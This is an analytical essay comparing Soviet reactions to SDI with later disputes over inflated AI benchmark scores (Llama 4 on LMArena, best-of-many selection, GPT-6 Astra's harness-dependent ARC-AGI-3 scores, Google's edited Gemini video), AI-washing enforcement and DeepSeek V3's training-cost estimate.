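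The Soviets knew some of these difficulties from experience. In the 1970s they ran a large programme, Terra-3, to develop lasers for missile defence, and they ended it in 1978 because the lasers could not do what was needed to stop a warhead. That failure gave them good reason to doubt a rival's claim that such weapons were nearly ready. Velikhov's group could ask whether the Americans were likely to have solved problems that Soviet engineers knew well, without having to show that any test was faked. Its forecast also held up, as the United States had no directed-energy defence in service when the Pentagon wound up SDI in 1993.

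In December 1986 a panel of leading Soviet scientists made a similar case in public. They said the Soviet Union could overwhelm or get around a space-based defence with orbiting mines, new missiles and other devices, for "a fraction" of what SDI would cost, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. Podvig thinks their public conclusions were almost certainly close to those of the commissioned report, which was written for Soviet officials. This suggests they were not just propaganda, even though the Soviet government had every reason to call SDI useless.

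### How the defence industry got its programmes approved

The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic about SDI than the political leadership or the military. For years its managers had won approval for projects by arguing that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans were building. In November 1984, for example, the government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. The American weapon was not part of SDI, and the industry did not claim that it was.

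By the summer of 1985 the industry had prepared a much bigger proposal. On 15 July the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two umbrella programmes. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based missile defence. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons.

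Much of this was old, although on paper it matched SDI. The core of D-20 was a new missile defence system for Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978. SK-1000 took in almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme then under way, including the Mir space station and the Energiya-Buran heavy rocket and shuttle. Mir had nothing to do with stopping American missile defences, but according to Podvig, the industry included it because projects labelled as a response to SDI had more reliable access to resources.

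The July decision can also be defended as a sensible hedge. It did not commit the Soviet Union to deploying anything, and its stated goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered defence. If American prototypes might appear around 2000, preparing by 1995 was reasonable, and a leader who accepted everything in Velikhov's report could have signed the decision. Hedging explains the research into lasers and interceptors but not the bundling.

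A later project, Albatros, shows the same incentives in a single design bureau. Albatros was a proposed intercontinental missile with a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid American defences. The government approved its development in February 1987. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which proposed it, was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development at the time, and Podvig describes Albatros as its way of getting one.

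The sceptical reports did not stop this, partly because they called for continued research on directed energy, which the industry could cite in its own favour. Officials who worried that new defences would destabilise the nuclear balance also had no alternative plan to offer in 1985, and the defence industry did not normally consider such worries when it chose projects. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that the scepticism conflicted with the interests of the ministries that built the weapons. The Ministry of General Machine Building already had designs for armed space stations, and a Soviet laser scientist recalled that its central analysis institute was full of "hotheads" who believed the more alarming speculation about SDI.

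Some Soviet officials may not have believed in SDI. Oleg Baklanov, who led the Soviet space industry in the 1980s and later the whole military-industrial complex, called it "a bluff and a myth" in a 1999 interview and said that building it would have cost the Americans an enormous amount for nothing. He was speaking with hindsight and may have been less sure in 1985. But if he already thought this then, the industry was asking for money to counter a programme that one of its own leaders did not expect to work.

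The Soviet Union's best-informed scientists had discounted the American claims, but SDI still shaped what the government approved. The people who assessed the claims did not control the budget, and those who proposed the programmes gained from treating the American effort as a serious threat, whether or not they believed in it. American officials could easily have mistaken the result for a successful bluff, because a new Soviet laser project looked the same from Washington whether fear or lobbying had produced it. Soviet weapons makers were also willing to bluff their own government. Time magazine repeated a journalist's story that technicians trying to sell the Kremlin a costly radar had claimed it detected and tracked an American shuttle launch, which NASA had in fact postponed. The story is second-hand, but it describes the same temptation to exaggerate for funding.

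### Why Gorbachev still wanted to stop SDI

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit missile defence. He repeatedly demanded that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. This is puzzling if his scientists were telling him that the system would not work. He had already asked his advisers in March 1986, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later said that if the Americans had oversold SDI, the Russians had "overbought it".

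Podvig (2013) suggests that Gorbachev wanted American help in restraining his own military-industrial complex. As long as the United States was developing space weapons, Soviet ministries could insist on doing the same, and Gorbachev was not confident that he could refuse them. An agreed limit would have taken away their best argument. On this reading, SDI's effect on Soviet politics gave him reason to seek a limit even if he did not believe the system would work.

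Westwick gives more weight to a fear that had little to do with missile defence: that devices in orbit could also hit targets on the ground. Soviet officials called these "space-strike weapons". A 25-megawatt laser powerful enough to destroy a rising missile might deliver similar energy to a city, more than enough to start fires or kill people with almost no warning. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that Washington was talking about defence while developing a new offensive weapon. American officials thought attacking ground targets was a poor use of lasers. Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Weinberger that Soviet experts knew it would be "foolishly expensive" to put such weapons in orbit (Ikle, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*). A group of physicists advising the State Department also concluded that such weapons were feasible but much less effective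 than nuclear ones.

If Westwick is right, Moscow was partly reacting to a capability that the Reagan administration had never claimed. Proof that SDI could not stop a missile attack would not have removed this fear, because a laser that is useless against thousands of warheads might still be able to burn a city. Both explanations can be true, since Soviet ministries that wanted money had reason to encourage the fear.

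Reykjavik was also where the bargaining-chip plan should have worked. Shultz advised Reagan to offer limits on SDI that would sacrifice little, or, as he put it, to "give them the sleeves from our vest". Gorbachev was offering the kind of concession that Benford's campaign had been meant to produce, but Reagan refused to trade. Ken Adelman, Reagan's arms control chief, later wrote that the president had "vastly exaggerated SDI's promise" by claiming that a system could be ready to deploy within a very few years. The plan needed Reagan's agreement, but he believed the exaggeration and would not give up SDI for a promise on paper.

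### Skif-DM, the laser station without a working weapon

Skif, a planned space station that would use a laser to destroy satellites, illustrates the course of the Soviet response. The Soviet Union began developing it in 1976 but had built no hardware by 1984, because no suitable laser existed. The ministry in charge then ordered a demonstration craft, Skif-D, with a laser developed for an aircraft. This laser could not have attacked satellites, but it was due to fly by the end of 1987.

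The decisions of July 1985 brought the flight forward to 1986. The industry could meet that date only by flying Skif-DM, a mock-up with little working equipment. Podvig describes Skif-DM and its new Energiya rocket as among the industry's highest priorities, since a launch would show that the industry could build complex systems in space and would help to justify the programmes it had just won. A spacecraft 37 metres long and weighing 80 tons would have impressed the Soviet leadership without showing that anyone had a laser weapon. In the terms used for the American tests, the flight was close to a staged demonstration, meant mainly for a domestic audience.

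The launch date slipped, and the engineers used the time to add some real equipment. By the autumn of 1986 the craft had a radar and a low-power laser for tracking targets, a set of targets to release in orbit, and an exhaust system designed for a laser that would fly on a later mission. But Gorbachev had just demanded at a summit that Reagan keep missile defence tests out of space. In February 1987 the commission overseeing the flight cancelled the target-tracking experiments and another that would have simulated firing a laser.

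The remaining payload was very large but had almost no function. According to Yonas, when Gorbachev arrived at the Baikonur launch site, he told the exhausted crew that there would be no launch and lectured them about weapons in space. Baklanov's team briefed him that evening on the rocket's technical achievements, and he gave permission the next day. Podvig says only that the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved the launch at the last moment.

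Energiya lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but Skif-DM never reached orbit. The craft was pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Podvig blames a software error in its guidance system, while Westwick blames a faulty guidance sensor. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback. By September all work on the next craft had stopped, though nobody formally cancelled it.

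Yonas goes further and argues that Gorbachev's real aim at Reykjavik was to stop this launch, because a promise to confine testing to the laboratory would have bound Baklanov as well as Reagan. This fits Podvig's account of what Gorbachev wanted, but nobody has produced a document in which Gorbachev says so. It is also odd that he let the launch go ahead if stopping it mattered that much to him. Yonas attributes the reversal to Gorbachev's changeable character, which is a weak explanation because it could account for almost any decision he made.

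### The cheaper answer

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, Gorbachev gave the Politburo a draft resolution on it (1986). The Politburo asked the military and the industry to speed up work on countermeasures against an American defence, especially its space-based part. The results went to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterwards.

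One of the two new programmes, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), aimed to get missiles past the defence. Engineers planned to shorten the time a missile's engines burn, when it is easiest to see and hit. They would also rotate the missile so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot, and add decoys and manoeuvring warheads. They studied giving the heavy R-36M2 missile eight separate second stages, so that a space-based defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one.

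The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, aimed to shoot down the defence's satellites. Soviet estimates put its cost at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. This somewhat overstates Kontseptsiya-R's cost advantage, because SK-1000 included many launchers and satellites that the Soviet Union wanted anyway. Even so, most of the countermeasures used proven technology, while the lasers in SK-1000 needed breakthroughs.

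Podvig argues that this gave the leadership the confidence to pursue arms reductions without first stopping SDI. Many accounts instead credit the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile. In February 1987 he told a Moscow forum, with Gorbachev in the audience, that linking arms cuts to SDI was a mistake. Within weeks Gorbachev dropped the link for intermediate-range missiles. Westwick doubts that one speech could have changed national policy so quickly, and work on countermeasures was already under way. At the Washington summit later that year, the two leaders signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. When Reagan said there that he intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." Still, Soviet negotiators kept raising SDI in the talks on long-range weapons until 1989.

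The Soviets never put most of the countermeasures into service. These were meant for use if arms control failed, and new features could not be added until the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. But some of the work continued after both SDI and the Soviet Union had ended. Engineers flew the gliding vehicle from Albatros twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as a response to a later American missile defence. Another branch of Albatros became the Topol-M missile, which Russia began placing in silos in 1997. Podvig concludes that SDI encouraged Moscow to invest in ballistic missiles, which its supporters had hoped it would discourage.

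### Whether the deception mattered, and what the response cost

None of this evidence connects Soviet decisions to a faked test. GAO found that the Army's deception plan never produced a fake hit, so Moscow had none to believe. The real hit in June 1984 might have impressed Soviet analysts who did not know that the target had been enhanced. Podvig's article mentions neither that hit nor the deception plan, but this is only weak evidence that nobody in Moscow cared, because Kataev's papers are a better source on what the defence industry proposed than on what Soviet intelligence made of a test over the Pacific.

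Moscow also had reasons for suspicion. In March 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) noted, Aviation Week reported that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a disinformation programme covering 15 to 20 weapons projects, including SDI. From then on, any Soviet analyst who read the American trade press could have discounted the official claims. Yonas wonders whether an earlier CIA scheme, which fed false technical information to Soviet spies, led to the frightening advice Gorbachev received before Reykjavik, but he has no document linking the two. The advice itself suggests a domestic source who wanted a Soviet programme, since it urged Gorbachev to delay the American one "to gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country".

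The cost of the response is harder to determine. Podvig considers estimates of Soviet military spending so unreliable that he judged the scale of the response by what the Soviets built and flew. By that measure it was modest, since most projects stayed on paper and only three anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests by 1990. Counting everything labelled anti-SDI could still easily bring the total to tens of billions. Yonas cites a figure of 16.5 billion roubles for the Energiya-Buran programme alone, but the Soviet Union had started that programme years before Reagan's speech. The four officials did not explain how they arrived at their number, and to calculate it they would have needed to know what Moscow would have spent without SDI.

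Podvig's conclusion may be slightly too strong. He writes that the big existing programmes needed no additional resources when they joined D-20 and SK-1000, but also that the industry was using SDI to raise its funding. Both can be true if joining mainly protected the existing programmes from cuts, or if the increases went to smaller projects. Without reliable budgets nobody can say how large the extra spending was, but a figure near tens of billions seems unlikely given so little new hardware.

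Whether SDI helped end the Cold War depends on more than money. According to a declassified paper in the Reagan Library's files of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, Gorbachev wanted to avoid pressure for much higher military spending. The paper called SDI "a factor here, but only one factor", and said that stealth aircraft and new conventional weapons might worry Moscow more. Podvig found that the efficiency of military spending became prominent in internal Soviet discussions only around 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI. Lukin may still have been right that American pressure damaged the Soviet elite's confidence, an effect that procurement papers would not record.

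The order of events counts against the claim that fear of SDI won Soviet concessions. Moscow returned to arms talks without changing its main positions, and its offer at Reykjavik depended on limits on SDI that Reagan refused. Moscow agreed to give up its intermediate-range missiles only after it had dropped its demand for those limits and found a cheap way to defeat the defence.

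## Inflated test scores and staged demonstrations by AI companies

GAO settled the dispute over the June 1984 interceptor test ten years after the flight. Outsiders can often settle a similar dispute about an AI system within days by using the system themselves and comparing its performance with the advertised score.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models for anyone to download. It advertised the larger one, Maverick, with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. That rating put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week later, the technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd.

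### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

University researchers launched the leaderboard in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. As *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains, a visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

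The operators rate AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each one a single number for its strength, because a simple count of wins would favor those that faced weak opponents. If two AI models have ratings R1 and R2, the chance that visitors prefer the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400)). *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of votes, and a 17-point lead just over 52 percent.

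The operators then calculate the ratings that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The ratings will put A 100 points above B and 200 above C, which implies that A would beat C about 76 percent of the time, even if no visitor compared the two. This lets the operators rank dozens of models without testing every pair, but it assumes that people's preferences are consistent in this way.

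Ratings based on a limited number of votes are uncertain, so Chiang and colleagues also calculate a range for each one. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. This rule favors new models, because a model with few votes has a wide range and keeps a high rank until enough visitors have shown that others are better.

Visitors vote for the answer they prefer. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with experts' judgements, but a visitor who cannot check an answer may go by its tone and layout. A company can therefore raise a model's rating by making its answers more pleasant to read without making them more accurate.

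### The model Meta entered and the model it released

Meta's announcement praised Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, gave the 1417 rating, which it credited to "an experimental chat version". The sentence was easy to misread because it paired the cost of the model Meta released with the score of a different one. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Willison first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying he had missed the wording about the experimental version.

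Other people noticed that the downloaded model performed much worse than the one on LMArena, even with the settings Meta recommended. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "chat optimized" (both quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

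The Decoder suggested that Meta had tuned the entered version to give detailed, well-structured and clearly formatted answers. With LMArena's Style Control setting, which is meant to separate an answer's content from its presentation, the entered version fell from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so either the setting didn't account for much of what voters liked, or the entered version was also better in other ways.

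The drop to 32nd may also make the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, and that older models ranked above some widely used Anthropic models. A developer choosing a model to write code would have learned little from either rank.

Meta's statement was literally true and disclosed that the score came from an experimental version, whereas nobody told Congress that the testers had made the target easier to see in the 1984 interceptor test. Meta's demonstration was still staged, because it made the success look more general than it was. Meta presented the score as a reason to use Maverick, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned it.

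Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported in January 2026 that he also said the team had raised its scores by running different models on different tests. LMArena had already established that the team used a different model on its leaderboard, but LeCun's remark is the main evidence that the team did the same with other tests. He was a senior insider, but he was also criticising the company as he left.

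A company that combines test scores from different variants of a model can advertise a system that does not exist. Suppose one variant scores 90 on conversation and 70 on coding, and another scores 70 on conversation and 90 on coding. A company that reports the better score on each test will publish 90 and 90, but no customer can get a model that scores 90 on both.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". That suggests Zuckerberg had not known how the team produced the scores, although he may have been angry only about the poor reception. If he did not know, the inflated results misled Meta's management as well as its customers, much as the Army's secret deception plan left Congress uninformed.

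The correction came quickly because Meta had published the model, so anyone could run it and LMArena could add it to the leaderboard and collect votes on it. LMArena also said it would change its policies to prevent a repeat. If Meta had kept Maverick on its own servers, it could have quietly given customers a different version from the one it entered, and the difference would have been much harder for them to prove.

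### Why the best of many scores is too high

About three weeks after the Llama 4 release, another dispute began over how companies chose the models they entered. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names and choose which one to publish. To count these models, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. A model listed as "kronus", for example, replied "Llama, trained by Meta."

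The researchers found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found no private models from university laboratories. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their makers, and the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 others. LMArena disputed much of the paper in its reply, but not these counts.

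A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score inflates that score, even if the versions are identical. Suppose it enters five copies of one model under different names. Each copy has a true rating of 1300, but different visitors judge each one, so the measured ratings are 1291, 1304, 1297, 1312 and 1296. If the company publishes only the highest, it gains 12 points without improving the model.

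The gain grows with the number of attempts. In the table, every copy has a true rating of 1300, and chance typically moves each measured rating by 10 points (one standard deviation). That much variation is realistic, since Singh and colleagues reported ranges of about 20 points on either side of the rating for new entries.

| Identical copies tested | Average rating of the best copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1300 |
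| 2 | 1306 |
| 5 | 1312 |
| 10 | 1315 |
| 27 | 1320 |
| 50 | 1322 |

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is too high on average whenever chance affects the scores. A single copy of a model has a 50 percent chance of scoring above its true rating, but with five copies, the chance that at least one does is 97 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the real leaderboard. The same small model was entered twice without LMArena's knowledge and received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena, now called Arena, replied that the identical model's two ratings had overlapping ranges, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company that may publish only the higher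 of two ratings benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures cannot be right for the same simulation, since extra attempts should never reduce the gain. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is half the gain in the table's last row and corresponds to noise of about 5 points instead of 10, which is plausible for a model with that many votes.

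Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. If a model's first 1,000 votes give it a lucky rating of 1320 and the next 9,000 give it 1300, its rating settles at about 1302. But companies advertise their scores on launch day, before most of those votes. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, its model's rating would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. That rule would have covered Meta's 27 models but not Google's 10.

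Private testing can also find a version that visitors really prefer. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants typically vary by 20 points around 1300, and chance shifts each measured rating by a typical 10 points, as before. The best measured rating will average about 1345. Of the 45 extra points, about 36 reflect a real preference among visitors and about 9 are luck, which more votes would remove. Arena considers it a benefit of private testing that companies can find their best models this way.

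Those 36 points are real if the rating measures how much people like a model's answers, but they may exaggerate the gain for a reader who takes it as a measure of general ability. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share from LMArena from zero to 70 percent increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but their results on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI system, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues partly answer this in their paper, which reports that results on ArenaHard and LMArena are very closely correlated.

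They also accused LMArena of favouring a few large companies through an unstated policy. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing policy did not. Even if nobody meant to exclude university laboratories, those that did not know about the option could not use it.

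Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena's operators were defending their own site. Neither side's interest in the dispute affects the proof that picking the best of several scores inflates the result, so a reader can accept the proof and still be unsure how large the inflation is.

LMArena defended itself by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that this ignored the main point, because companies could still test dozens of models, choose the winner and keep the other scores hidden. The rule had also just failed with Llama 4, when LMArena published a score for a model that Meta had not released. Collecting more votes would not have corrected that score, because it would only have made the experimental version's score more precise.

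Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once, perhaps to three. If a company tests 27 variants and publishes all the scores, readers can see whether the top variant scored well above the others or was just the luckiest of several similar ones. GAO needed the same kind of record to judge the claim that a Brilliant Pebbles flight was 90 percent successful.

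### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test in September 2026, but this time the test's organiser published both. The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

To play a game, an AI model needs software called a harness, which shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in each of two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between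 turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are each the best of six results. Reporting the best result makes little difference for the 99.9 percent figure, since the average across the six levels is 98.3 percent. It makes more difference in the Standard harness, where the results range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, but ARC Prize published all of them, so readers can see the spread.

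Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. This suggests that Astra lost points in the Standard harness mostly because it could not keep track of what it had already worked out. The 99.9 percent run in the Adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7 percent run in the Standard harness cost $26,000.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented the 99.9 percent score as reaching the top of the benchmark. It also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used as its baseline the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. The 96 percent came from the Provider Adapter, which the quotation does not mention.

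Much of the press coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the comparison was unfair because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The comparison makes Astra look about 13 times better than Sol, but in the Standard harness Astra's score was 8 times higher, which is still a very large improvement.

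The ratio would probably have been even smaller if the comparison had been made on equal terms in OpenAI's preferred setup. In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard test understated its models' abilities. The two settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level.

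OpenAI has a good argument that the higher score matters, because customers can use the features that produced it. For them, 99.9 percent may be the better guide. Someone comparing OpenAI with its competitors needs a test that treats every company alike, which is why ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness. ARC Prize also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

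Readers could discount the 99.9 percent because ARC Prize had published the lower score with it. If OpenAI's 99.9 percent had been the only published result, a sceptical reader could have guessed that the company had chosen favourable conditions, but not how much they raised the score. The two scores show that at maximum effort the different harness accounts for 36 points. Readers do not have to judge OpenAI's honesty, because ARC Prize ran both tests and labelled them. Both scores were public, whichever one OpenAI chose to advertise.

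On 3 September, the day the results came out, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score and explained the difference. Willison also gave both scores. But the mismatched comparison with Sol spread widely, so publishing the test conditions does not ensure that people will read them.

ARC Prize also benefits from a record score, which draws attention to its benchmark, but its report limited the claim. The organization wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

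### Google's edited Gemini video

In an older example, Google edited the promotional video that demonstrated its Gemini model at launch in December 2023. In the video, Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands through a camera and talk about what they were doing as they did it. It recognised a drawing of a duck and worked out that the person was playing rock, paper, scissors.

Google later told Bloomberg that the spoken conversation in its Gemini video had never taken place. The makers had given Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts, then added the spoken exchange afterwards. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had used still images and typed prompts.

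The prompts had also given Gemini more help than the video showed. In an accompanying post for developers, Google explained that for rock, paper, scissors it had given Gemini pictures of all three hand positions at once and hinted that they were part of a game. Recognising the game from those pictures is much easier than from a live video with no hint. A Google executive defended the video by saying that its prompts and answers were real and that it was meant to inspire developers.

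As with the enhanced target in 1984, the result was real, but the audience could not see the assistance. But Google published its prompts, so journalists could compare them with the video within days. About a year later, both Google and OpenAI offered systems that could hold spoken conversations about live video. The 2023 video was therefore mostly wrong about when the capability would exist, which still mattered to customers and competitors making decisions that month.

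### Which false claims the law punishes

None of these companies broke an obvious law by presenting its results this way. American regulators have instead acted against smaller firms that claimed to use AI they did not have. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers. One of them, Toronto-based Delphia, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC (2024) found that it did not have the AI capabilities it claimed.

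The other adviser, Global Predictions of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "[e]xpert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. Global Predictions' penalty also covered false advertising of a tax service and an improper clause in its contracts.

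Lawyers call this kind of false claim "AI washing". *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024), by the law firm O'Melveny, described the two cases as the first of their kind, but *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that the SEC had already settled an earlier one.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that Nate used AI to complete customers' purchases without human help. Prosecutors alleged that almost none of the purchases were automated and that workers overseas completed them by hand. The criminal charges are a much stronger deterrent than a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars.

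The Delphia and Nate cases were relatively simple to judge because the claims were about whether a capability existed. Investigators with access to a company's records can find out whether an algorithm used clients' data, or who completed a purchase, without having to assess how good the AI was.

Companies can also face legal action for exaggerating how well a product works. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have evidence before they make a factual claim. It can therefore challenge an exaggeration without proving that anyone knew it was false. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission alleged that the tool did little better than chance on ordinary text.

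A company is harder to punish for a true score obtained under favourable conditions. Securities law covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by leaving out an important fact, but Meta had disclosed that its score came from an experimental chat version. An investor would also have to show that a leaderboard position mattered to the value of a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising. The people who downloaded Maverick had paid nothing for it. OpenAI would be even harder to accuse, because both of Astra's scores were public on launch day.

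The law mostly permits vague praise, such as calling a model the most intelligent in the world, and sincere predictions, such as saying that it will soon transform medicine. Courts treat vague praise as ordinary sales talk. A prediction is not false just because it fails to come true, but it is fraud if the speaker does not believe it. The SDI managers' optimistic estimates for Brilliant Pebbles would probably have been lawful under this standard.

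Securities and advertising law also protects investors and customers, but it does little for a rival company or foreign government that overreacts to a boast. Some of the claims that matter most to rivals are about systems outsiders cannot try, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, or companies' figures for how much of their research AI now does. A company that knowingly gave investors a false figure of this kind could be committing fraud, but proving it would require the company's internal records. A regulator can subpoena those records, while a competitor deciding whether to speed up its own work usually has only the announcement.

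## DeepSeek's training cost and how Washington read it

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an AI model that anyone could download. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, and noted in the same paragraph that this excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later, many American investors and politicians were treating the figure as the price of matching an American AI company. DeepSeek had not claimed this, so most of the exaggeration came from its audience.

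### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by a rental price. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the hours into three stages. In pre-training, V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek then extended the length of text the model could handle at once, and finally trained it to follow instructions. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules.

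| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, or 49,152 chip-hours a day, so pre-training took about 54 days. The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rent. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the total is an estimate, not a bill it paid. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the cluster would have cost about $61 million. Counting all of that toward V3 would also be wrong, since DeepSeek could use the chips again for its next model.

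DeepSeek wrote that the sum excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see what it contributed.) The sum covers only chip-hours, so it also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and none of the three stages includes the work of building that model.

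*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, gives some idea of what such a count can miss. To choose one setting, the researchers tried four values in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. These runs used 36,864 chip-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training. A team that counted only the run it kept would report a quarter of the chip-hours it used. The researchers preferred to report how long training took, but they also noted that their largest model would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, a figure few people would take as the full cost of matching OpenAI.

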